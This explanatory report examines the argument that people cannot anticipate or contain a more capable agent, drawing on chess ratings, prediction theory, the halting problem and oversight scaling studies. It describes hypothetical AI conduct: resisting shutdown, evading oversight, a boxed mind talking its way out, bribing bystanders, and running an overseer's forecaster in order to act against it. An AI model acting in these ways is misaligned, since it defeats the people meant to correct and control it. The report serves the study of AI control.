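# Why humans may be unable to anticipate or defend against the plans of a more competent agent

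## The argument and the terms it uses

According to a well-known argument in AI safety, people could not count on anticipating the plans of an agent much more capable than they are. A chess novice, for example, cannot list a grandmaster's threats in advance and prepare an answer to each, because doing so takes skill that a novice lacks. Similarly, if people build an AI system that plans better than they do across most subjects, and its goals conflict with theirs, then safeguards that depend on foreseeing its plans may fail, and so may human supervision of the system.

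In this report, an overseer is a person, team or AI system that has to judge, approve or stop what another agent does, such as an engineer who reads a program before it runs. The competence gap between two parties is the difference in their skill at reaching their goals in a given domain. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess may be very bad at arranging a bank loan, so anyone who bases an argument on a competence gap has to specify the domain.

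The argument runs as follows.

1. In a rich domain (roughly, one too large and irregular for the weaker party to search completely), the weaker party cannot predict exactly what the stronger party will do.
2. The weaker party can still predict that the stronger party will tend to get its way.
3. Some of the stronger party's winning plans use options that the weaker party has not thought of, or facts that it does not have.
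4. So a defence that consists of foreseeing plans and blocking them leaves gaps, and the stronger party can find them.
5. The real world is a rich domain.
6. So human oversight of a superhuman agent with conflicting goals is unreliable.

Step 1 is called Vinge's Principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The usual proof is that anyone who could predict each of a stronger player's moves could make those moves and be just as strong. The danger comes from step 2, because the moves that the weaker party fails to foresee tend to work. A player who picks moves at random is also hard to predict but poses no threat. Being unsure of the moves but confident of the result is called Vingean uncertainty. The extreme case of step 3 is strong uncontainability, where the weaker party would not expect the plan to work even after hearing it described.

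The argument depends mostly on the inference to step 4. Suppose the guards at a bank list every way they can think of to rob the vault, and block each one. A better burglar may think of one they missed, but nothing so far guarantees that they missed any. With a small enough vault, the guards might have covered everything, which is why the argument needs step 5.

The conclusion also allows that unreliable oversight can succeed, by luck or because the agent makes a mistake. Step 4 covers only defences that depend on foreseeing the agent's plan. A guard who fills a vault with concrete, for example, does not need to know how a burglar plans to break in. If enough of human oversight could work without such foresight, step 6 would not follow.

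### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only if the agent's goals conflict with those of humans. Patients cannot predict what a good surgeon will do next, but they benefit from the surgeon's skill. Goals conflict if one side gets more of what it wants when the other gets less. This does not require malice, just as chess opponents do not have to dislike each other.

A highly skilled agent need not come into conflict with its overseers. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out what would lead a program to resist its own off-switch. The program would have to understand that it runs on a machine people can turn off, and that its goals will probably go unmet if somebody does. It would also have to reason backwards from goals to actions across many subjects. A chess engine far above human strength does neither. The argument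 describes only what follows if an AI system works against its overseers; whether any existing or future system would do so is a separate dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue both points in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose", and the chapter's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to counter or contain a superintelligent AI "a dicey affair". A reader can accept that much and still doubt the rest of the book, as Kraus (2025) does in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, which treats the larger case as open.

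The argument also requires a real gap in competence in the domain where the conflict takes place. Surprise is poor evidence of such a gap. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a program can baffle people simply because it searches a part of the space that they handle badly, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

Finally, the stronger party needs freedom to act. Yudkowsky's example is a human novice playing one of the best chess programs. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can predict its behavior in the wider world very well. The program can affect only the position of the pieces, so it will not reach out and upset the board. As long as that stays true, the program's superiority can only make the novice lose games.

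### From a rejection letter to a definition

The idea came from a difficulty in writing fiction. Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", which the SF Encyclopedia places in the March 1966 issue of the magazine *Analog*, is about a chimpanzee whose mind is linked to a computer. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human with the same advantage. In a passage reprinted in the reference entry *Vinge's Law*, he recalled once trying something similar and sending it to John Campbell, the magazine's editor, whose reply began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge took this as a lesson to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise.

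Yudkowsky later stated the moral as a rule that a character cannot be much smarter than the author, because the author would have to be that smart to know how the character would think. Authors can cheat a little by choosing a puzzle they already know the answer to, planting the tools for solving it in an earlier chapter, and decreeing that a clever-sounding idea works. A defender in the real world cannot do any of this. The opponent picks the puzzle, and a clever-sounding countermeasure may fail.

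In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) turned the writer's problem into a forecast. He wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" at the point where minds greater than human ones appeared. The essay also contains an early version of the present argument, aimed at the proposal to confine such a mind and use only its answers. Vinge imagined a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of theirs. He had little doubt that within a few such years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He did not specify the advice and did not think he needed to. The prisoner's only advantage in this example is speed. Vinge thought that a mind of higher quality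 would differ from ours more profoundly than a fast one, and compared the fast mind to a dog's mind run at very high speed, which might not reach one human insight in a thousand years.

The vocabulary dates from 2015, when Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, defined an agent as cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. The related Arbital entry, *Vinge's Principle*, limits the claim about unpredictable moves to domains too complicated for perfect play.

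### Rich domains

A domain is rich relative to a particular party if two conditions hold. The space of strategies is too large and irregular for the party to search for all the best ones, and the party cannot easily prove from the known rules that an event is impossible or a goal is unreachable.

Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition for any attentive adult. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a few simple habits guarantee a draw. Yudkowsky notes that even a perfect player can only draw against someone who has those habits, so even an enormous gap in competence gives no advantage.

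In chess, White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 possible continuations after one move each, and the tree keeps branching for dozens of moves. Nobody can search all of it, and nobody looking at a complicated middlegame can prove by inspection that there is no forced loss fifteen moves ahead. The rules still exclude a great deal. For example, a bishop can never leave the colour of square it starts on, and losing the game does not physically harm the player.

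When the same game is played in a real room, the opponent can also win by means that aren't chess moves. The opponent can offer the other player money to lose, bribe the referee, remove a piece while nobody is looking, put something in the coffee, or tamper with the cameras so that an honest player appears to have cheated. Studying chess would not reveal any of these options. The same problem applies to tic-tac-toe. Yudkowsky's guarantee of a draw holds only if the program cannot, to use a deliberately silly example, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its human opponent. A simple game stays simple only while nothing outside it can affect the result, and every actual game is played in the physical world, whether on a table or on a computer.

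Size alone does not make a domain rich. The account in *Advanced agent properties* also requires that additional thinking should lead to better results, and excludes the case of a single peak hidden somewhere in a perfectly flat plain. Guessing a long random password is like that. There are vastly many possibilities, but no guess gives a hint about the next, so a genius has no edge over a patient fool. (The genius may of course give up guessing and telephone the password's owner, pretending to be from technical support. That is the real room again.)

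Step 5 is a judgement about the world, supported by examples like these and not by a theorem. It seems a safe judgement for an agent that can talk to people, write software or spend money. It may well be wrong for a program that can only move chess pieces, and in that case the argument does not get past step 4.

### Putting a number on the gap

"More competent" is a loose phrase, and chess players have a tighter one. The Elo rating, named after the chess master Arpad Elo, assigns each player a number based on past results, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. In the form that Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, set out for American tournaments, the weaker player's prospects are:

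expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400))

The gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. At a gap of 200 rating points, 10^(200/400) is about 3.16, so the weaker player's expected score is 1/4.16, or 24%. This falls to 1/11, or 9%, at 400 points and 1/101, or 1%, at 800. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. The world chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table based on a slightly different curve, which gives the weaker player 24% at 200 points, 8% at 400 and zero above 735.

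Real games follow the curve fairly well. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) checked it against 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010. In the 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, the weaker players took almost 12% of the points, somewhat more than either version predicts. With gaps of 700 to 900 points, the stronger players typically scored between 98% and 100%. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (Berg) also found that weaker players did better than predicted in about 2.1 million games between strong human players. But in nearly 100,000 games between chess programs, it found that the weaker programs did worse than predicted when the gap was large. Berg does not explain this reversal, and it supports only tentative conclusions.

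These numbers make step 2 precise for chess, but applying them elsewhere requires care. An expected score is an average over many games, while an overseer may care about a single contest. An underdog's expected score of 9% may also come largely from draws, and it is not obvious what would count as a draw in a dispute over whether to switch off a machine.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless applies the formula to scalable oversight, meaning methods intended to let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems. The paper treats oversight as a game in which a weaker AI guard tries to stop a stronger AI system from getting past it. Each system has one rating for general ability and another for the game. In the paper's model, a system below some level of general ability cannot play the game at all, and its game rating stays flat. Above that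 level, the game rating rises in a straight line until further ability stops helping, then goes flat again. The slope of the line strongly affects the guard's chance of winning. If guard and opponent are on the same line and its slope is one half, a general gap of 400 points shrinks to 200 in the game, and the guard's chance of winning is 24% rather than 9%.

To test the model, Engels and colleagues had language models write programs for a game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who opens with 1 and then always lands on 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose. The programs' ratings rose with the general ability of the models that wrote them, then levelled off once the models had found this rule, much as skill at tic-tac-toe levels off. Chess has no such ceiling near the human level. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2,882, the highest any person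 has reached, and the programs in Berg's sample are rated from 2,901 to 3,496. The human and program ratings come from separate pools of players, so the difference between them means little. But the programs' own ratings span almost 600 points. Under the formula, the lowest-rated program, which is still stronger than any human, would score about 3% of the points against the highest-rated one.

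## Why a weaker agent cannot predict a stronger agent's moves

The usual example of Vinge's Principle is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a club player could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in every position, the player could make the same moves and play at world-championship level. Club players do not play that well, so they cannot predict Deep Blue's moves this reliably, and neither can anyone else who plays worse than Deep Blue.

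Even the people who build a stronger agent cannot predict its moves. LessWrong's reference entry *Vingean uncertainty* points out that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to foresee its moves to make it play better than they did. According to Arbital, an AI system that designed a more capable successor would likewise have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor would do.

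*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. If someone could predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take, even if they know its goals.

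### What the proof takes for granted

The proof treats being smart as making the right decisions, and it assumes that anyone who knows those decisions can carry them out. This assumption holds in chess, where a child can move a pawn as well as a grandmaster, but not in sprinting, where a spectator may know exactly what the fastest runner will do and still be unable to do it. The proof therefore covers only choices among actions that the predictor could also take, such as moving a piece, sending a message or typing a line of code. Most of what an AI system does through a computer consists of such actions.

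The proof also leaves out time. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and arrive at its exact move. This is right in principle, but Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million chess positions a second. A person who handled one position a second, without sleeping, would need over three years to reproduce one second of Deep Blue's search and over 500 years to reproduce three minutes. The weaker party still cannot predict the move before the stronger party makes it. An overseer who can make the stronger party wait gains some time to work out the move, but not the centuries that reproducing the search would take.

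A quicker way to predict Deep Blue would be to own a second Deep Blue. Arbital's version of the argument allows for this by specifying that the person predicts without machine aid. Someone with a second machine under the table really does play as well as Deep Blue, so the argument survives if the person and the machine count as one player. The exception matters for AI, because a company that builds a system can usually run another copy of it. Given the same inputs and the same random numbers, the copy should produce the same output, and an overseer can then see the exact move before the original makes it. (This does not work if the original will be responding to events that have not happened yet.)

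The overseer in this example knows the move but not the reasons for it, and must decide whether it is dangerous. Yampolskiy's proof does not apply to that decision. Many chess players can follow a checkmate they could never have found, once someone shows it to them, and some defences in later sections rely on checking answers in this way.

Prediction also depends on information. A weak chess player who has seen a grandmaster's preparation notes can predict the first fifteen moves of the game. A guard who doesn't know that the back door is unlocked may fail to predict a burglar of ordinary skill who does. The argument compares two agents with the same information and the same time to think, but overseers of AI systems may have more or less of either than the systems they oversee.

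The proof applies only in rich domains, so it does not cover tic-tac-toe. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that programmers can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code and control it fully.

The earlier paper concludes from unpredictability that AI can never be completely safe, although it can be made safer. The proof alone does not show that complete safety is impossible. Nobody can predict all the moves of a strong chess program, but its programmers can be certain that it will never move a bishop to a square of the other colour. To guarantee that a system never does a particular thing, they need to know one fact about all the actions open to it, not which action it will choose. Whether anyone could establish such a fact about an AI system that acts in the real world is a separate and much harder question.

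### Predicting some of the moves

Yampolskiy grants that people may still predict a superintelligence better than chance, but this can fall far short of exact prediction. Suppose a spectator has a 60% chance of guessing each of an engine's moves correctly, independently of the other guesses. The chance of guessing ten moves in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. For twenty moves it is about one in 27,000, and for forty moves, a typical length for a game, it is about 1.3 in a billion. Even a spectator who is right 95% of the time would guess all forty moves correctly in only about 13% of games.

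Real guesses are not independent, because some positions are much easier than others. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) call a position forcing if only one move prevents a quick defeat or keeps an advantage. Players of any reasonable skill are more likely to choose the engine's first choice in such positions. Suppose the spectator still guesses 60% of moves correctly on average, but guesses 90% in the one game in ten that consists almost entirely of forced moves and a little under 57% in the others. The chance of guessing forty moves in a row then rises from about one in a billion to about one in 700, almost entirely because of the forced games.

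Measured rates are lower than 60%, at least for ordinary players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared people's moves with those of Stockfish, a traditional chess engine, and Leela, which uses a neural network. The best version of Leela matched people's moves 46% of the time, and every version of Stockfish matched them less often. People would therefore predict that version of Leela correctly 46% of the time if they guessed that it would make the same move they would. They may not be able to guess much better, because a player who had a better idea of the engine's move would have a good reason to play it.

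More surprisingly, the match rate depended little on the players' skill. A version of Leela rated 2700 matched 40% of the moves of players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 alike. Yet by the Elo formula, a player rated 1100 should score only about 1% against one rated 1900. The difference between these two players must lie almost entirely in something the match rate does not measure, such as how bad their moves are when they differ from Leela's. For example, the stronger player may find the second-best move where the weaker one loses a queen.

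This makes it hard to infer much from a match rate. An overseer who correctly predicts 40% of an AI system's actions could be nearly as capable as the system or far less capable. If a mismatched move counts as a surprise, this is also evidence against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between predictor and predicted. The early versions of Leela, which moved almost at random, matched human moves less often than the strong versions did. Becoming competent made Leela somewhat more predictable, presumably because good players of all kinds find the obvious moves.

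Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, came to this subject through an accusation of cheating. During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's manager accused Vladimir Kramnik, Topalov's opponent, of using an engine, arguing that too many of Kramnik's moves matched its choices. In *Chess Research and Public Interests*, Regan (2026) describes trying to reproduce the matches behind the accusation. Even counting them was awkward, because an engine changes its preferred move as it searches deeper, and the count depends on when somebody stops the search. In some positions several moves are equally good, and failing to predict which one an engine will pick does no harm. Regan also adopted the principle that the more the best move's value exceeds that of the others, the more likely a strong human player is to find it.

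A defender's correct predictions will therefore tend to be of moves that took little skill to find. Match rates from human games may also overstate how well people can predict an engine. In a comparison covering over 3.5 million moves, Regan and colleagues found that positions in games between humans offer fewer reasonable moves than positions in games between computers. People seem to prefer to settle matters early. An engine that can steer the game toward positions with many good options will probably be harder to predict than in positions that people chose.

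The imitation argument also limits partial prediction, though less strictly. If copying all of an engine's moves makes a player as strong as the engine, copying a few should make the player somewhat stronger. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) estimates this effect for cheats who consult an engine only occasionally. In games between engines set to a rating of 1500, a player using one scheme for choosing when to get help scored an average of 0.71, compared with about 0.5 for evenly matched players. People are worse than engines at converting an advantage into a win, so a more realistic figure for human players is 0.63. By the Elo formula, that equals an advantage of about 90 rating points.

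A player who could foresee the engine's choice in those same few positions, and knew which guesses to trust, would gain about 90 points without cheating. A player's rating already reflects whatever foresight the player has, so a player who remains at 1500 evidently lacks this additional foresight. Such a player can still guess the engine's move correctly in a critical position, but not trust the guess and play something else.

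Partial prediction can also mean predicting roughly. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. For some automata, the only way to find out what every cell will do is to run the whole process. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler rules could still reproduce the large-scale behavior of some of these. The chess equivalent is predicting who will win, which the next section covers.

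### A sequence to defeat any predictor

The imitation argument depends on a loose idea of one agent being smarter than another, but a more exact result about prediction does not. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proves that no single program can learn to predict every endless sequence of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The predictor reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however many it makes first.

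The proof is a recipe for a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. At each step, run the predictor on the digits so far, see what it predicts, and write down the opposite. If p stands for the predictor and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on for the digits, the recipe is

next digit = 1 − p(digits so far)

For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. It guesses 0, so the recipe writes 1. It then guesses 1, so the recipe writes 0, and so on, giving 101010... The predictor is wrong every time, even though a small child could continue the sequence. A better predictor would notice the alternation, but the same recipe applied to that predictor gives some other sequence on which it is always wrong. Guessing randomly doesn't solve the problem either, because the recipe can write whichever digit the predictor is less likely to guess, which holds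 its success rate to about one half.

Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor by the length of the shortest program that does the same job. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The program that defeats a predictor consists of the predictor plus a few lines to reverse its output. If c is the length of those extra lines, then

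K(defeating sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c

Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It cannot learn the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence must have complexity greater than n. The predictor must then have complexity greater than n − c. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be at least roughly that complex itself.

The predictor need not be much more complex than that. Legg constructs one that runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, discards those whose output disagrees with the digits so far, and predicts the next digit that one of the remaining programs outputs. The only hard part is knowing how many of the programs run forever, so the predictor has to include that number. For n = 1,000, the predictor is about 1,021 bits long, plus a constant.

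But a simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. One example is a million random bits followed by endless zeros. Any program that generates this sequence has to contain the random bits, so it can't be short. Yet a predictor that always guesses 0 will make only about half a million mistakes, and none after the zeros begin. Slightly more sophisticated predictors can learn any repeating pattern, however long and irregular the repeating part is.

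Legg's theorems do not show that a sufficiently clever opponent can outwit every predictor of manageable size. A complex program is not necessarily competent, since one that prints a million random digits is very complex but would not win a game. Also, the sequence that defeats a predictor exists only because something checks the prediction at every step and does the opposite, which an agent with its own goals often cannot do without undermining those goals. For example, a chess player whose queen has just been captured will be a queen down if they refuse to make the obvious recapture because everyone expects it.

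Another of Legg's results shows that one fixed, short predictor can learn the output of any program, however long, that writes its digits reasonably quickly (specifically, one that from some point on needs fewer than 2^n steps to reach digit n). An AI system that has to act in real time is surely fast enough to qualify. The real obstacle is that the predictor needs too much computation for anyone ever to use it. To guess the digit after the first n, it runs every program of length n or less for 2^(n+1) steps. With n = 50, that is about 5 × 10^30 steps in total, which would take about 160,000 years on a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second.

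Legg also notes that the main theorem still holds if complexity includes running time, because reversing a digit takes almost no time. This version is more relevant to real agents, because an agent that can run its overseer's forecasting method with a little computing power to spare can act against the forecast whenever that suits it. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, draws on earlier work by Legg to analyse matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, one winning if the coins match and the other if they differ. Between players that follow fixed rules, the game becomes an arms race in computing power, and a player with enough of it to learn an accurate model of the other always wins. Hibbard simulated long series of these games in which the agents also competed for computing resources. Over a wide range of settings, one agent ended up with all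 the resources and the other never recovered.

Hibbard's games became stable when the agents made random choices more often. In matching pennies, an agent that tosses a fair coin breaks even on average against any opponent, however capable, so a weak agent can easily be as unpredictable as a strong one. Being unpredictable while still playing well is much harder in a game like chess, where most random moves are bad.

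An overseer who already had an extremely powerful forecaster might still be unable to prove that it was reliable. Legg shows that any consistent system of mathematics that can express the question has a complexity threshold. For any level of complexity above it, nobody can prove within that system that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even though such predictors exist. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits. The overseer could still test the forecaster, but successful tests would cover only the cases tried.

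### The halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues for a stronger result, that nobody can determine whether a superintelligent system is safe. It bases this argument on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure gives the right answer for every program. The standard proof uses the same trick as Legg's. For any proposed procedure, one can write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

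Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a checker that can examine any program and any input and report correctly whether running the program will harm people. They then describe a program that first runs some other program, sealed off from the outside world so that it can do no damage, and harms people if that other program finishes. The combined program is harmful if and only if the sealed-off program halts. A perfect checker could therefore be used to solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do this, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

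The reasoning is sound, but it concerns all possible programs, and an overseer is usually interested in one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this objection. A program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, even though nobody can predict what every conceivable program will do. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem although no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on whether anyone can predict advanced AI, point out that manufacturers make reliable pocket calculators although no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will always behave like one.

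Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so checking the machine would mean checking everything it might run. CSER replies that engineers could build a system that does not run arbitrary programs. It also observes that a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, as Turing noted, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and having this ability does not make them unpredictable in principle.

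The proposal to restrict what a system can run is logically sound, but it would probably make the system much less useful. Today's AI systems are useful in large part because they routinely write and run new programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 result by Dale Schuurmans that a language model with an external memory can carry out any computation. They argue that developers should have to show that they can build a highly capable system without this ability, and they see no promising way to do it.

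The argument also has a gap that does not depend on what the machine can run. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some method stops it when it would do harm *and* allows it to act otherwise. An overseer may be willing to drop the second requirement. A checker could block every program that it had not proved harmless within an hour. If its proofs were sound, it would never let a harmful program through, but it would also block many harmless ones. The theorem does not rule out such a checker, though the checker might block everything worth running, which is roughly what Alfonseca and colleagues expect. They point out that formal verification, or proving that software behaves as intended, works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those for scheduling trains. They think a machine that takes in the state of the whole world and works on problems like epidemics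 and poverty would be far beyond this method.

Even tiny programs can be very hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, simple machines that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before stopping. One machine with only five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps and then halts. When they wrote, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. This fits CSER's point, since the general problem of telling whether a program will halt remains unsolvable, but people still solved these instances of it. Doing so took decades, though, and the machines are vastly simpler than any AI system.

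The halting argument also has little to do with intelligence. The program in the proof is simple, with only two instructions, and the theorem would hold in a world without AI. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to a nuclear war, but people don't worry about it. They also accept that approximate checks remain possible, with an error rate that might be very small but never zero. They doubt whether this everyday confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. There are good reasons to share this doubt, but they come from the imitation argument, which is about a gap in competence, rather than from the halting problem.

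Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to do better with an argument about a single system. They suggest that an intelligent agent cannot know for certain how its deliberation will end without deliberating. If somebody had a method, simpler than the agent, for predicting with certainty whether the agent would decide to do harm, a sufficiently intelligent agent could apply the method to itself and know the outcome in advance. They conclude that, since this is impossible, no such method exists.

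Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss several weak points in their argument. The predictor might be more complex than the agent without being intelligent itself. Developers might also be able to prevent the agent from accessing the prediction method or its own source code, although nobody knows how to do that reliably. Most importantly, the argument applies only to predictions made with certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high confidence, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of knowing that one will not have ice cream for dinner. They concede that their argument does not rule out methods that only estimate the probability of harm.

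They are still pessimistic about such methods, partly because of the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. They take it to mean that anything that controls a system must have a structure matching the system's, so a controller for an advanced AI system would be about as complex as the system and just as hard to trust. This seems to apply the theorem too broadly, since it concerns regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible. An overseer who would settle for cruder control, such as cutting off a system's internet access, does not need to model everything the system might think of doing online.

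## Why the result can be predicted when the moves cannot

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes a visitor to an unfamiliar city who gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but is quite sure it will end up at the airport. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable. Astronomers predict where a planet will be next year by starting from where it is now and working forward step by step. The visitor can predict the destination without being able to predict any of the steps, and does not need to know where in the city the drive begins.

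Step 2 of the argument makes this kind of forecast about an opponent. According to LessWrong's entry on Vingean uncertainty, as a program becomes more capable, people should become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. For instance, Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would steer towards positions it rated highly.

A commenter on a rerun of *Belief in Intelligence* objects that the same is true of coins. Nobody can predict a single toss, but in 1,000 tosses the number of heads will be between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. That range, however, can be calculated from the probability of heads on each toss. Another commenter, on *Belief in Intelligence* itself, notes that with a chess player like Kasparov, even a probability for each of the player's choices would not be enough to predict the result.

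### RandomBlue

LessWrong's entry demonstrates this with an imaginary player. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer who has no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. This forecast is vague but well calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves will occur, so moves rated at 5% happen 5% of the time. A second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities the observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The observer therefore makes the same forecast of the next move for both players. Yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue, which in this case chooses among the legal moves with equal probability.

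RandomBlue would play better if it drew its moves from a strong player's forecasts, but it would still be much weaker than Deep Blue. Suppose the forecast at each turn gives just 3% probability to moves that lose a piece, because the forecaster has not noticed the loss. RandomBlue will then make at least one of these blunders in about 70% of forty-move games. Deep Blue will make hardly any, because it can identify them.

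A much smaller game shows why the observer's two expectations are consistent. A player must choose between moves A and B. One wins and the other loses, and the observer can't tell which is which. An expert can tell, while a random player tosses a coin. Either way, the observer gives A a 50% chance. The player's chance of winning is

P(win) = P(A) × P(win if A) + P(B) × P(win if B)

The coin-tosser's chance of choosing correctly is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. The expert's is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1, or 100%, because the expert plays A only if A wins. If the game consists of ten such choices and one wrong choice loses it, the expert still wins every time and the coin-tosser wins one game in 1,024.

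The chess expert has no hidden information. The rules and the position determine which moves win, and the observer knows both. LessWrong's explanation is that the observer lacks logical omniscience, meaning knowledge of every consequence of what one already knows. An observer who had it would see that A wins and be certain that the expert will play it, so the forecasts for the expert and the coin-tosser would no longer match. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of their book's online companion. The rules of chess fix a vast structure of possible games, and a stronger player knows more truths about that structure. The observer is much like someone who is sure that a locksmith will open a safe but does not know the combination.

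The observer should also react differently to a surprising move depending on who makes it. Suppose the observer thinks move x is best, and Deep Blue plays z. Deep Blue picks the move it rates highest, so it must rate z above x, perhaps because x has a hidden flaw. But it also rated z above the other 18 moves, and those are unlikely to all have hidden flaws, so z is probably much better than it looked.

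For example, suppose z gives up the queen for no visible return, and the observer thinks that such a sacrifice works 1% of the time. Suppose also that Deep Blue would play it in 90% of the positions where it works and 0.1% of those where it does not. Deep Blue would then play it about 1% of the time overall, and about 90% of those sacrifices would work, so an observer who sees one should raise the chance that it works from 1% to about 90%. RandomBlue would also play the sacrifice about 1% of the time, but equally often whether it works or not. When RandomBlue plays it, the chance stays at 1% and the observer can expect a quick win.

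Predicting the result depends on knowing which player is stronger. If an AI agent does something apparently pointless, its overseer has to decide whether it has blundered or seen something the overseer missed. The overseer cannot tell from the move alone, and the best guide is how the agent has done at similar tasks before.

### What the forecast needs

The airport passenger knows very little, but must know that the friend wants to get them to their flight, plans well enough to do it, and knows the city, as the essay on Read the Sequences explains. The essay's chess example shows that such a forecast can also be wrong. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell Kasparov's skill from that of an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", and would guess the same move for either of them. Believing that Kasparov is better still means expecting him to beat Mr. G, and a win for Mr. G would count against that belief.

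In chess, everybody knows the players' goals. Elsewhere, hearing that a skilled agent will probably get what it wants tells us very little unless we know what that is, and skill reveals little about an agent's goals. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* by Yudkowsky and Soares, also from the book's companion, explains why. Two excellent weather forecasters will make similar forecasts because they are predicting the same weather, but two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war will try to bring about opposite results.

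Still, an observer can sometimes predict part of the result without knowing the goal. LessWrong's entry gives the example of people finding an alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power was for, because power is useful for so many things. Soares seems to reason similarly in Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, saying that most possible outcomes would be bad for people because flourishing people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. This claim is about which goals AI systems would have and what those goals would require, so an AI system's record of winning contests cannot support it.

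Evidence of competence has to come from the domain in question. Kasparov's chess results, for example, do not show that he can find his way to the airport. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current AI systems incapable of taking control from humanity. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down.

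The result is predictable only if it is also possible to play better than the weaker party does. Most adults can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so it would be a mistake to bet on the more intelligent player in that game.

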